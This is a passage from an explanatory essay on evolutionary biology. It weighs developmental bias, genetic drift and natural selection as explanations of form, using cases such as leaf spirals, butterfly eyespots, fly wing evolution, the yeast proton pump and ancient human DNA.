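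In *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, Isaac Salazar-Ciudad objects that "constraint" and "bias" misrepresent what development does. The words suggest that bodies would vary equally in every direction if development didn't interfere, but without development there would be no bodies to vary. The objection is fair, but the terms remain useful for comparing the variants that arise with others that a biologist could imagine.

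### Constraint on adaptation and constraint on form

People who build optimality models usually discover constraints when an animal does worse than predicted. For example, a bird may ignore a rich food source because it can't see the difference between that source and a poor one. David Stephens and John Krebs argued in 1986 that nobody would have grounds for proposing a constraint without a model of the best design. Amundson calls this kind of limit a constraint on adaptation, meaning that a fitter variant cannot arise. He argues that embryologists usually mean a constraint on form, meaning that development cannot produce certain shapes, whether or not they would be fitter.

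His main example is the spiral arrangement of leaves on a stem. In one common pattern, each leaf grows 3/5 of a turn around the stem from the previous one, so the sixth leaf is directly above the first. Other plants have fractions such as 5/8 or 8/13. These numbers all belong to the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the previous two. As the numbers increase, the angle between successive leaves approaches about 137.5 degrees, measured the shorter way round.

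In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Chauncey Wright proposed that the arrangement of leaves around a stem was adaptive because, at exactly the limiting angle, no leaf would ever be directly above another, so none would completely shade a lower one from an overhead sun. The biologist D'Arcy Thompson objected that infinitely many other angles have the same property. The most common patterns also have small numbers, and their leaves often overlap.

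Graeme Mitchison showed in 1977 that growth alone could produce the Fibonacci series in leaf arrangement. In his model, which does not include sunlight, the growing tip and the existing leaves release a substance that stops new leaves from forming nearby. Each new leaf forms at the first place where the concentration is low enough, which produces Fibonacci spirals.

Karl Niklas then simulated plants with different spirals and found that some caught less light than others. But a plant with a poor spiral could catch as much light as the rest if its leaves were further apart or tilted differently. He concluded that the spiral was not a developmental constraint in the strict sense. Amundson replies that Niklas ruled out only a constraint on adaptation. Plants still can't produce most of the other spirals, so there is a constraint on form.

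A constraint on form reduces adaptation only if it rules out a form that would have done better. Sometimes it clearly does, as when a species cannot evolve immunity to a disease that kills its young. But nobody knows whether a lizard would do better with two bones in its upper arm, and no such lizards exist to study.

The embryologist Pere Alberch described how biologists could, in principle, find constraints on form without measuring fitness. If they plotted the shapes of all the animals in a group, they would find clusters with gaps between them. They could then take animals from one cluster, remove as much selection as possible, raise the mutation rate, and let them breed for many generations. The descendants would fill the gaps if selection had kept them empty, but most of the gaps would remain if development was the cause.

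### Whether constraints compete with selection

Optimality modellers such as Maynard Smith hold that constraints only determine the available options, and that selection explains the outcome. Reeve and Sherman defend the priority of selection differently, by asking what would happen if a mutant missing from the population appeared. If it would leave fewer offspring than the existing form, selection is enough to explain why the existing form persists. Biologists need a constraint to explain the mutant's absence only if it would do better.

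Structuralists, who explain form by the rules of growth, answer that selection can't have removed a mutant that never existed. Reeve and Sherman ask what would keep a trait in place today, while structuralists ask why the lineage has that trait at all, so both explanations can be correct. They compete only when they answer the same question, such as whether no species has a particular form because it arose and failed or because it hardly ever arose.

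Some philosophers doubt that a constraint can cause anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether it can depends on what counts as a cause. If a cause must transfer something, such as energy, a constraint is only part of the background against which selection acts. If a cause is anything that would have changed the outcome had it been different, a constraint can be a cause.

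A bias in mutation is an easier case. Suppose two new shell shapes would be equally good, mutation produces the first nine times as often as the second, and whichever arises first takes over. About nine populations in ten will end up with the first shape. Reversing the bias would reverse these proportions. Selection spreads the new shape in every population, but the bias explains why most populations end up with the first.

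The philosopher Roger Sansom proposed applying this reasoning to real lineages by comparing those that have a constraint with those that lack it. If the two groups are otherwise alike but evolve differently, the constraint has made a difference. This seems to be the right test for both hard limits and biases, though lineages are rarely alike in every other respect.

### Which toes amphibians lose

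Frogs and salamanders nearly provide such a comparison. The African clawed frog and the axolotl, a Mexican salamander, both have five toes on each hind foot, but the last toe to form is the innermost in the frog and the outermost in the axolotl.

In 1983 and 1985, Alberch and Emily Gale reported treating the developing hind limbs of frogs and axolotls with colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing. The treated limbs had fewer cells and often grew fewer toes. Frogs tended to lose the innermost toe first and axolotls the outermost, which in each case is the toe that normally forms last. Similarly, wild frog species with fewer toes tend to lack the innermost, and four-toed salamanders usually lack the outermost.

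The experiment produced the same difference between frogs and salamanders in animals that no one had selected for fewer toes. Development therefore offers a good explanation of which toe disappears, although an adaptationist could suggest that frogs have less use for an inner toe and salamanders for an outer one. Development doesn't explain why some lineages lost a toe at all. The loss may have been useful in itself or a by-product of smaller bodies. The experiment shows how a limb with too few cells develops, but because it used colchicine rather than mutations, it doesn't show how often mutations produce such limbs.

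Very small salamanders provide natural evidence that limb size affects the skeleton. Hanken (1989), in *Development and Evolution in Amphibians*, describes the Mexican genus *Thorius*, whose adults can be as short as 1.3 centimetres without the tail. Most four-limbed species have one characteristic arrangement of wrist or ankle bones. *Thorius* has 18, with four to nine separate cartilages, and has tended to evolve fewer cartilages. A single population can have four arrangements in the forelimb alone, and many individuals have different arrangements on the left and right. Small size seems to have made new forms possible as well as removing parts.

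The rarity of species with more than five toes probably has a different explanation. People are sometimes born with six fingers or toes, so development can produce them. Galis, van Alphen and Metz argue that extra toes are rare because the mutations that cause them also harm other parts of the embryo. They expect these side effects to be weaker in amphibians, where the number of bones in the hands and feet varies more and frogs occasionally have six toes. If they are right, six-toed variants arise but selection removes them. Many biologists would still call this a constraint, since the extra toe can't evolve without the damage, but it doesn't limit which forms development can produce.

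### Selecting for a butterfly that development may not produce

Breeders can also look for a limit by selecting strongly for a form that seems to be missing. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, did this with the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana*. Its wings have rows of eyespots, each with a white centre, a black ring and a gold ring.

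The researchers studied the eyespots' size and their proportions of black and gold. In the starting population, butterflies with one large eyespot tended to have other large ones, and those with one especially golden eyespot tended to have other golden ones. The genetic correlation between two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour. Based on these correlations alone, size and colour should have responded to selection in similar ways.

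For each feature, the researchers selected some populations for the same change in two eyespots, such as making both larger. They selected others for opposite changes, such as making one blacker and the other more golden. They kept two populations for every combination and bred them for ten generations. Averaged over these populations and both eyespots, the responses per unit of selection were:

| Feature | Same change in both eyespots | Opposite changes |
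|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Selection could easily make one eyespot larger and the other smaller, and it produced size combinations absent from the starting population. It could also make both eyespots blacker or both more golden, but ten generations of selection for opposite colours produced no new colour combinations.

Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how eyespots develop. Cells at the centre of each eyespot release a chemical signal, and a stronger signal makes a larger eyespot. Each centre has its own signal, so one eyespot can change size without the others. Colour depends on how strongly the surrounding cells respond, and that response seems to be the same across a wide area of the wing. The researchers checked this by damaging the wing between two eyespots, which makes an extra eyespot grow there. The extra eyespots were more golden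 in populations selected for gold than in populations selected for black, although no one had selected for colour in that part of the wing.

Ten generations of one laboratory stock can't rule out a rare mutation that would separate the colours. The estimated genetic correlation for colour, 0.68, has a standard error of 0.15, so the colours may have been more tightly linked from the start than the estimate suggests. Other *Bicyclus* species provide some evidence that the limit lasts longer, since their eyespots on the same wing surface often differ in size but have similar proportions of black and gold. Predators or mates could favour matching colours, but such selection would not explain why the researchers failed to breed mismatched ones.

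### Forty million years of fly wings

Fruit flies allow a comparison over much longer periods. In *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet on each of more than 50,000 wings. They estimated how much variation new mutations produce in *Drosophila melanogaster*, how much heritable variation one population of that species contains, and how fast wings have diverged among more than 100 species.

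The three patterns were very similar. Species differ most in the directions in which mutations change the wing most. Mutational variance accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the rate of divergence across directions, with both on a logarithmic scale. Where mutation produced twice as much variance, species had diverged about twice as fast. *Variation in mutational (co)variances* cites a similar match for the size of nematode embryos over 100 million years.

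The wings have evolved far too slowly for mutation to limit their evolution in any simple way, though the evidence for such a limit looks strong. Mutation would produce as much variance in only 187 generations as evolution has produced among species in a million years, which is 10 million generations at ten a year. The observed rate is less than a ten-thousandth of the rate expected from genetic drift without selection. Breeders can also change wing shape further in tens of generations than these lineages typically changed in a million years.

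Houle and colleagues considered two possible explanations for their results. Most mutations that alter the wing may also do harm elsewhere, leaving few that can contribute to evolution. But this would require the harmful mutations to have the same pattern of effects on the wing as the useful ones, which they thought implausible. Alternatively, selection may have shaped the mutations' effects over time, so that development now varies most in the directions in which selection most often allows change. They noted that models generally give reason to doubt this, and concluded that no available model readily explained all of their results.

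Two papers from 2026 propose that selection keeps wing evolution slow. In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) let individual flies compete for mates and counted their offspring. Among 1,806 flies with complete records, those with wing shapes further from the average had less reproductive success, and the effect was much stronger in males. This is stabilising selection, which favours average forms over extreme ones.

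Brändén and De Lisle doubt that the wings themselves affected the flies' success, because flies in small laboratory vials have little need to fly well. Flies missing some wing cross-veins also did no worse than others, although there were only 29 of them. More likely, mutations that alter the wing also reduce success in some other way, and selection against those other effects keeps wings close to average.

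They then asked whether selection of this strength could explain how similar the species are. In their model, drift pushes lineages apart and selection pulls each one back towards the same best shape. The variance among species eventually settles at

*V = G / (2αNₑ)*

where *G* is the heritable variance within a species, *α* is the strength of the pull, and *Nₑ* is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals that would give the observed amount of drift. They estimated *α* as 0.00017, which means that a displaced population returns halfway to the best shape in about 4,000 generations. The model matches the real differences among species if *Nₑ* is about 140, with an upper confidence limit near 5,000.

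Some wild fruit flies have effective populations that small, but some estimates for *D. melanogaster* exceed a million. At a million, the formula gives about 7,000 times too little variance among species, so selection towards one fixed shape would make wings more similar than they are. Brändén and De Lisle accept that a single best shape for all flies is implausible and suggest that the best shape may differ between lineages or change over time.

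Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes a simpler kind of selection, on wing size alone. Persistent selection on a trait uses up its heritable variation. In *D. melanogaster*, wing size has 72 times as much heritable variance as one generation of mutation adds, while the median for shape traits is 347 times, so size does seem to be under stronger selection. Cai simulated 20 populations of 500 flies for 20,000 generations, with selection on size only. Wing shape still diverged most in the directions in which mutation produced the most variation, and it diverged about a hundred times more slowly than without selection. Explaining the divergence of real wings would require a slowdown of about ten thousand times. Cai suggests that stronger selection could close the gap, though no one has shown that selection on wing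 size is strong enough in nature.

These selectionist accounts explain the speed of wing evolution better than its direction. Cai's simulation starts from the measured pattern of mutation. Brändén and De Lisle found the strongest selection on the most variable features of the wing, so selection of this kind can't explain why those features vary most. They think development is probably the main cause of that pattern.

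Work on another family of flies supports them. In *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (2023), Rohner and Berger studied the small differences between the left and right wings of individual *Sepsis punctum* flies, whose family separated from fruit flies about 64 million years ago. Both wings have the same genes, so these differences come mainly from accidents of development. The amount of left-right difference in each direction of shape change accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in mutational variance across directions in *D. melanogaster*, and for 38 per cent of the variation in how fast fruit fly species had diverged. In *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (2025), Rohner and Berger extended the comparison to 43 fly families and 185 million years, and again found that development varies most in the directions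 in which wings have diverged most.

On the simplest reading of these results, development largely determines which changes in wing shape are common, and selection then removes most of that variation. Ancient selection may still have shaped how wings develop, which would make today's bias partly a product of selection. That would be hard to detect by measuring living flies.

### A bias towards simple forms

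Iain Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that evolution tends to produce simple and symmetrical forms, even when selection doesn't favour them. They examined clusters of proteins, the folded shapes of RNA molecules, and a model of the genes that control cell division in yeast. In each case, simple outcomes were much more common than they would be if every possible outcome were equally likely.

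The explanation depends on how many genomes produce each form. Suppose a genome has 30 positions, each either 0 or 1. A simple form requires particular values at 10 positions, so the other 20 can have any values, and 2²⁰ genomes (about a million) produce it. A complex form requires particular values at 20 positions, so only 2¹⁰ genomes (1,024) produce it. A random genome is 1,024 times as likely to produce the simple form as the complex one. Symmetrical forms tend to need fewer instructions because an organism can use the same instruction for several parts.

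If the simple form arises about once every ten generations, the complex one will arise about once every 10,000. Even if the complex form would be somewhat fitter, the simple one may spread long before the complex one appears. The complex form would then have to compete in a population that the simple form has already changed.

Johnston and his colleagues tested this by simulating the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. Shapes with 16 tiles were fittest, however the tiles were arranged. There are about 13 million ways to join 16 squares edge to edge, and only five of them have all the symmetries of a square. The simulated populations reached these five shapes far more often than they would have if every shape were equally likely to arise. Since selection did not act on the arrangement of the tiles, the symmetry is explained by a bias in which shapes arose.

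Martin, Camargo and Louis, in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found a similar bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a short list of numerical "genes". Dawkins used them to show how much selection can build from random mutations. Martin and her colleagues found that random mutations produce some figures many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that the common ones tend to be simple.

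In a simulation, researchers can make every shape equally fit and so rule out selection for symmetry. They can't do this for the proteins in living cells, where symmetrical clusters may be more stable or work better. The simulations therefore show that a bias could produce the observed symmetry, but not how much of it came from the bias.

### Equally good solutions

History can determine which of several forms evolves, even when development can produce all of them. Gould and Lewontin illustrated this with *Cerion*, a West Indian land snail. On rocky, windy coasts, its populations almost always evolve white, thick and squat shells, and Gould and Lewontin accepted the usual adaptive explanations for all three features. But there are at least two developmental routes to a white shell, two to a thick one, and three patterns of growth that make a shell squat. All 12 combinations of these occur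 in the Bahamas.

Selection explains why both populations have white, thick, squat shells, but the route each took may depend only on which useful variants happened to arise there first. Gould and Lewontin therefore doubted that anyone would learn much by asking why one island's combination suited that island better than another island's combination would. Lewontin had made the same point about rhinoceroses in 1978. Their horns may protect them from predators, but that is no reason to think that one horn works better in India and two work better in Africa.

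A simple model shows how selection can turn a small difference in starting point into a lasting one. Most snail species have shells that coil to the right, some have shells that coil to the left, and in many species two snails that coil in opposite directions have trouble mating. Suppose that they can't mate at all, that snails meet at random, and that offspring coil like their parents. If *p* is the share of right-coiling snails, a fraction *p²* of meetings are between two of them and *(1 − p)²* are between two left-coiling snails. The share in the next generation is

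*p′ = p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]*

A population that starts with 60 per cent right-coiling snails has more than 99 per cent after four generations, while one that starts with 40 per cent has less than 1 per cent. Neither direction is better in itself, and selection is equally strong in both populations. To explain why snails in one population coil to the right and those in the other to the left, a biologist has to know the proportion of right-coiling snails each population started with.

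The *Cerion* case is less certain, because nobody can tell by looking whether two solutions are equally good. One way of thickening a shell might take more calcium or more time, and islands may differ in how much that matters. Biologists could raise snails with different combinations together on the same coast and count the survivors. If the local combination consistently survived best on its own island, selection would explain that difference too.

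## Chance: genetic drift and neutral evolution

In the model of coiling snails, whichever direction starts in the majority takes over, and chance alone can determine the initial majority. Suppose a storm carries five snails to an empty island from a place where right and left coiling are equally common. Most of the founders are as likely to coil to the right as to the left. Gould and Lewontin, who put genetic drift first in their list of alternatives to adaptation, noted that new species often begin as small isolated populations like this one.

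### Drift as sampling error

Drift doesn't need a storm, because every generation is a sample of the one before. In a population of *N* animals with two copies of each gene, the next generation receives 2*N* copies, more or less at random, from its parents. If half of the parents' copies are allele A, the share of A among the offspring will probably be close to a half but not exactly a half, just as 2,000 tosses of a coin seldom give exactly 1,000 heads. For an allele with share *p*, the typical size of this error (its standard deviation) is

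*√[p(1 − p) / 2N]*

When an allele makes up half the copies of a gene, chance typically changes its share by about 1 percentage point per generation in a diploid population of 1,000 and by about 11 points in a population of ten. Each generation is a random sample of the one before it, so the share wanders instead of returning to where it began. If no new mutations arise, one allele eventually becomes fixed, meaning it is the only one left.

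An allele that has no effect on fitness becomes fixed with a probability equal to its current frequency. Eventually, every copy of the gene will descend from just one of today's 2*N* copies, and without selection each is equally likely to be that ancestor. A new mutation starts as a single copy, so its probability of fixation is 1/(2*N*).

### The chance that a mutation spreads

In 1962 Kimura worked out the corresponding probability for a mutation that does affect fitness:

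*u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))*

Here *u* is the probability that a new mutation becomes fixed, *N* is the number of breeding individuals, and *e* is about 2.718. The selection coefficient *s* is the proportion by which one copy of the mutation raises fitness. Two copies raise it by 2*s*, and *s* is negative if the mutation is harmful. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* gives a more general version, in which the allele can start at any frequency *p*. For organisms with two copies of each gene, the numerator is then *1 − e^(−4Nsp)*, which gives the formula above when *p* is 1/(2*N*).

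| Effect on fitness (*s*) | Chance of fixation, *N* = 1,000 | Chance of fixation, *N* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| −0.0005 | 0.00016 | effectively 0 |

A mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through the population, whatever the population's size. It usually disappears within a few generations, while its few carriers may all die young or happen not to pass it on. It is therefore risky to assume that the right mutation for some adaptation was bound to turn up. Suppose a particular change in the DNA arises once in every 100 million copies per generation, which is roughly the human rate. In a population of 1,000, it will arise about once every 50,000 generations. If it gives a 1 per cent advantage, a copy that spreads will arise only about once every 2.5 million generations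 on average.

Harmful mutations can also spread. In the smaller population, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.05 per cent has a 0.00016 chance of becoming fixed, nearly a third of a neutral mutation's chance. An equally small improvement has a 0.0012 chance, so if the harmful mutations arise ten times as often, more of them will become fixed. In the larger population, selection almost always prevents harmful mutations of this size from becoming fixed. As a rough rule, drift has a strong influence when the size of *s*, whether positive or negative, is no larger than about 1/*N*.

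The formula treats the population's size and the mutation's effect as constant. *From Bad to Good* points out that it also assumes the mutant lineage doesn't change further before the mutation becomes fixed or disappears. A harmful mutation can have a higher chance of becoming fixed than the formula predicts if a later mutation makes it useful.

### The neutral theory

Kimura's neutral theory of 1968 holds that most differences in DNA and proteins, both between and within species, are mutations that had no appreciable effect on fitness and spread by drift. The theory allows that many new mutations are harmful, but selection removes these before they become common, so they contribute little to the differences between species. It also holds that beneficial mutations are too rare to account for many of the differences.

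The theory also predicts a rate of change. If each copy of a gene acquires a neutral mutation with probability *μ* per generation, the population acquires 2*Nμ* of them. Each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of becoming fixed, so neutral mutations become fixed at a rate of

*2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ*

The rate at which neutral mutations spread to every member of a population does not depend on the population's size. Larger populations produce more neutral mutations, but each one is less likely to spread that far. If the mutation rate stays constant, neutral differences between species should therefore accumulate steadily, which is one explanation of the "molecular clock" that biologists use to date when species separated.

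Kimura attributed the evolution of well-adapted bodies and behaviour to natural selection. A biologist can therefore accept the neutral theory and still explain a bird's wing or a wasp's sex ratio by selection. In the 1970s Tomoko Ohta, who worked with Kimura, extended the theory to slightly harmful mutations, which behave as neutral in small populations but not in large ones.

Early experiments supported the view that beneficial mutations are rare. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how researchers relaxed selection on fruit flies, bacteria and yeast, let mutations accumulate, and found that fitness declined. Because these experiments measured the combined effect of many mutations, they could show that most mutations with an effect were harmful, but they gave a poor estimate of how many were helpful.

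### Complexity without benefit

In *The Origins of Genome Architecture* (2007), the geneticist Michael Lynch used drift to explain why the genomes of animals and plants are so much larger and more elaborate than those of bacteria. Many animal genes contain introns, stretches of DNA whose transcript the cell must cut out before making a protein. The cell needs particular sequences to find where to cut, and a mutation in any of them can ruin the gene, so an extra intron is slightly harmful, other things being equal.

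In a population of 10,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in a million has 98 per cent of a neutral mutation's chance of becoming fixed, so selection hardly affects it. In a population of 10 million, its chance is effectively zero. Bacteria tend to have enormous populations and compact genomes, while large animals tend to have small populations and genomes full of introns and other extra DNA. Lynch argues that this extra DNA could accumulate without providing any benefit. Some of it became useful later, as when cells began to make several proteins from one gene by cutting its transcript in different ways.

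The calculation is sound, but the comparison between species is weaker evidence than it looks, because bacteria and vertebrates differ in many ways besides population size. In 2010 Kenneth Whitney and Theodore Garland reanalysed Lynch's data on about 30 species, allowing for how closely the species were related. Lynch's measure combines population size with mutation rate, and they found no significant association between it and either genome size or the number of introns. The reanalysis leaves open how much of the difference drift explains, though it has too few independent comparisons to refute Lynch.

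Extra material can also become indispensable without ever improving the organism. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes how a useless RNA molecule that selection fails to remove may happen to perform part of another molecule's function. Mutations can then damage that other molecule without much harm to the cell, until the cell needs both. Biologists call this process constructive neutral evolution.

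### The yeast proton pump

The best-studied case is a pump that moves protons across membranes inside cells and so makes some compartments acidic. Part of the pump is a ring of proteins. In animals and most other organisms with complex cells, the ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. In fungi it also contains a third, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, proposed that the third protein became necessary as follows:

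1. A copying error duplicated the gene for an ancestral protein that could fill the places of both Vma3 and Vma11. At first the two copies were interchangeable.
2. One copy, the ancestor of Vma3, lost the ability to attach to one side of Vma16. This would have broken the pump before the duplication, but now the other copy could fill the gap.
3. The other copy, the ancestor of Vma11, lost a different attachment and could no longer fill the places that Vma3 fills.
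4. Neither copy could now complete the ring with Vma16 alone. From then on, selection removed mutations that disabled either of them.

The second and third steps could have occurred in either order. To test the proposal, Finnigan and his colleagues inferred the most probable sequences of the ancestral proteins from 139 present-day sequences. They made the genes for these proteins and put them into yeast that lacked one or more of its own ring proteins. Such yeast can't grow in surroundings with a lot of calcium, so growth shows that the pump is working.

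The single ancestral protein restored growth in yeast without Vma3 and in yeast without Vma11. Together with the ancestral version of Vma16, it could replace all three modern proteins. But after the duplication, one descendant could replace only Vma3 and the other only Vma11. A single mutation from each lineage was enough to produce most of this difference. When the researchers put one of these mutations into the ancestral protein, the protein could no longer replace Vma3. The other mutation greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11 but did not abolish it.

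Yeast's need for Vma11 today doesn't show that adding it improved the pump. The ring has three specialised parts, each with its own place, and removing any of them stops the pump, so a biologist who knew only modern yeast could easily take the ring for a product of design by selection. Selection preserves the three-part ring because losing a part would be harmful, and it would have preserved the two-part ring for the same reason if the duplication had never happened. Returning to two parts is also difficult, since many mutations can destroy an attachment and few can restore it. Joseph Thornton, the senior researcher, said in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use 'molecular time travel' to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012) that such complexes "really aren't like precision-engineered machines at all".

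The experiments show that the ring acquired no new function that yeast needs for growth under the conditions tested, but they do not establish that the mutations spread by drift. Finnigan and colleagues allow that specialisation may have raised fitness, and the mutation that stopped the ancestral protein from replacing Vma3 also made it better at replacing Vma11. If early fungi had large populations, even a slight effect on fitness would have influenced whether a mutation spread. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. The repetition could mean that such harmless losses arise easily or that selection favours the division of labour.

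*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* calls the reconstruction of ancestral proteins the "gold standard" for testing such claims, and corrects the yeast work's count of subunits in the ring from six to ten. It also describes a case that shows the method can detect a benefit. Vertebrate haemoglobin is a complex of four protein chains. The step from one chain to two may have been neutral, but the step from two to four immediately changed how the protein works by allowing the chains to cooperate.

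### Selection in ancient human DNA

Until recently, biologists had to infer past selection in humans mainly from the genomes of living people. Ancient DNA lets them track an allele's frequency over time, but frequencies change through migration and drift as well as selection. To separate these causes, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, measured how closely each pair of people in their sample was related, then tested whether the date at which people lived helped to predict their alleles beyond what relatedness predicted. A consistent trend suggests directional selection, which pushes an allele's frequency steadily up or down.

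The sample included 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a period of 18,000 years. Akbari and his colleagues found 479 places in the genome where the probability of directional selection was above 99 per cent, and the median strength of selection at these places was 0.86 per cent. Under a looser standard, where they expected half the results to be false, they found 7,689 places outside a region of immune genes, which implies more than 3,800 real cases. One allele that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease rose in frequency from almost zero to about 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years, perhaps because it protected people against some infection.

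These results show many more cases of recent selection than earlier scans had found, but they don't show that selection is the main cause of genetic change. Akbari and his colleagues estimated that directional selection accounts for only 2.16 per cent of the changes in allele frequency. The rest includes drift and selection that changes direction, which their method can't tell apart. The percentage can be this small even with thousands of selected alleles because frequencies change throughout the genome. Most variants are also statistically associated with a selected one nearby, so the regions affected by selection make up most of the genome.

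In 2023 the Zoonomia Project compared 240 species of mammal and found that at least 10.7 per cent of the human genome had changed more slowly than neutral DNA would, a sign that selection has preserved it. The share of the genome shaped by selection is therefore about 2 per cent if we count recent changes in frequency, about 11 per cent if we count long-term preservation, and nearly all of it if we count the neighbourhood of selected variants.

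The number of places in the genome that appear to be selected also depends on the sample and the method. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 ancient and present-day people from five parts of the world and found 31 significant signals of selection. Of 38 places that earlier studies had reported outside the immune region, only 18 met the standard set by Akbari and colleagues. Most of the others seem to reflect mixing between populations that already had different allele frequencies, so biologists may confidently explain why an allele was useful when selection never favoured it.

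### Beneficial mutations in a changing environment

Jianzhi Zhang's group at the University of Michigan has challenged the neutral theory's assumption that beneficial mutations are rare. The university reports that the group made as many as 8,000 individual mutations in yeast and measured their effects on fitness. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, combined data of this kind and found that about 1 per cent of protein-altering mutations are beneficial under the experimental conditions.

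Suppose a population has ten million members, and only 1 per cent of mutations raise fitness by 0.1 per cent, while the others are neutral. By Kimura's formula, each beneficial mutation is 40,000 times as likely to become fixed as a neutral one, so about 400 beneficial mutations will become fixed for every neutral one. Mutations that alter proteins should then accumulate much faster than silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged, but comparisons between species usually show that protein-altering mutations accumulate more slowly.

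Song and colleagues attribute this to changes in the environment. A mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in another, which geneticists call antagonistic pleiotropy. Suppose an allele at a frequency of 1 per cent multiplies its carriers' relative success by 1.02 per generation for 100 generations, and then by 0.97 for the next 100. It will rise to about 7 per cent and then fall to about 0.35 per cent. Selection acts on the allele throughout, but it never becomes fixed, so a comparison of distant species would show no trace of it. The mutations that do become fixed are mostly neutral.

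To test this, the group let yeast evolve for about 800 generations in ten changing environments, each made up of ten growth media, and compared it with yeast in the same media kept constant. They treated a mutation as beneficial if the same gene had mutated in at least two of 12 replicate populations. At least nine of the ten changing environments showed signs of antagonistic pleiotropy, and beneficial mutations generally made up a smaller share of all mutations there than in constant media. The difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten sets taken separately. The researchers sequenced just one clone from each population, so some mutations they counted as fixed may not have been. They argue this would have made the difference look smaller than it was.

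The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but it can't show how often that mechanism operates in nature. One referee objected that the fitness measurements came from very artificial environments. A field study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations*, partly answers this, since it also found more beneficial mutations than biologists had expected. Evidence on the trade-offs is mixed. Sane, Miranda and Agashe (2018), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations*, tested 80 mutations in *Escherichia coli* on different carbon sources. Only 11 per cent of all the mutations, and about 4 per cent of the beneficial ones, were helpful on some sources and harmful on others. Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions*, found in a model that drift removes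 beneficial mutations with trade-offs more often than it removes other beneficial mutations.

Ancient DNA shows reversals of the kind Zhang's group describes. An allele that makes people with two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. Akbari and colleagues suggest that different diseases became common at different times. They also found that about two-thirds of the favoured alleles are too old to have been under constant selection of the present strength, which would already have fixed them.

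If Zhang's group is right, the neutral theory describes the long-term result fairly well but is wrong about the process. Populations would always be adapting, but to conditions that kept changing, so they would rarely have the best available alleles. This would not restore the view that Gould and Lewontin attacked.

### From molecules to visible traits

Much of this dispute does not bear directly on visible traits, because most changes in DNA do not affect an animal's form or behaviour. Even if 98 per cent of changes in allele frequency were due to drift, the 2 per cent due to selection could include most of those that matter for how animals live. Visible traits also need not follow the molecular pattern. The skull measurements in the chin study had changed far more than would be expected from drift, and fruit fly wings have changed far less.

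Drift matters more when many genes affect a trait. Gould and Lewontin argued that selection on each gene may then be so weak that many genes end up with the less useful allele. Suppose a 1 per cent advantage depends equally on 100 genes, so that each useful allele raises fitness by 0.01 per cent. In a population of 1,000, a new useful allele has a 0.06 per cent chance of becoming fixed, and an equally harmful one has a 0.04 per cent chance. Chance will often decide which allele becomes fixed at any one gene. But the useful allele has the same small advantage at all 100 genes, so selection can still move the trait as a whole in the favoured direction.

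In one change of this kind, Akbari and colleagues found that combinations of alleles that predict schizophrenia today became less common over the past 10,000 years, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The trend remained statistically detectable until they had removed 825 places in the genome from the analysis, so no small group of genes was responsible. They caution that these alleles may have had different effects in ancient societies, and that selection may have acted on another trait the alleles influence.

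One study of height shows why biologists need to allow for ancestry and drift before they look for an advantage. In a simple analysis, the alleles that predict height changed in frequency over time by more than chance seemed able to explain. When the researchers accounted for how the people were related, the evidence for selection on height disappeared.

Constructive neutral evolution might also affect behaviour, not just proteins. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit (2025) argue in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* that it can make behaviour more complex without making it more useful. If parent birds already sat on their chicks to hide them from predators, mutations that weakened the chicks' ability to keep themselves warm would do little harm and could spread by drift. Eventually the chicks would need their parents' warmth to survive, and an observer might wrongly conclude that brooding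 evolved to keep them warm. Testing this would be much harder than testing the history of the yeast pump, because nobody can recreate the behaviour of an extinct bird and measure how well its chicks survive.

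## Just-so stories and how adaptive explanations are tested

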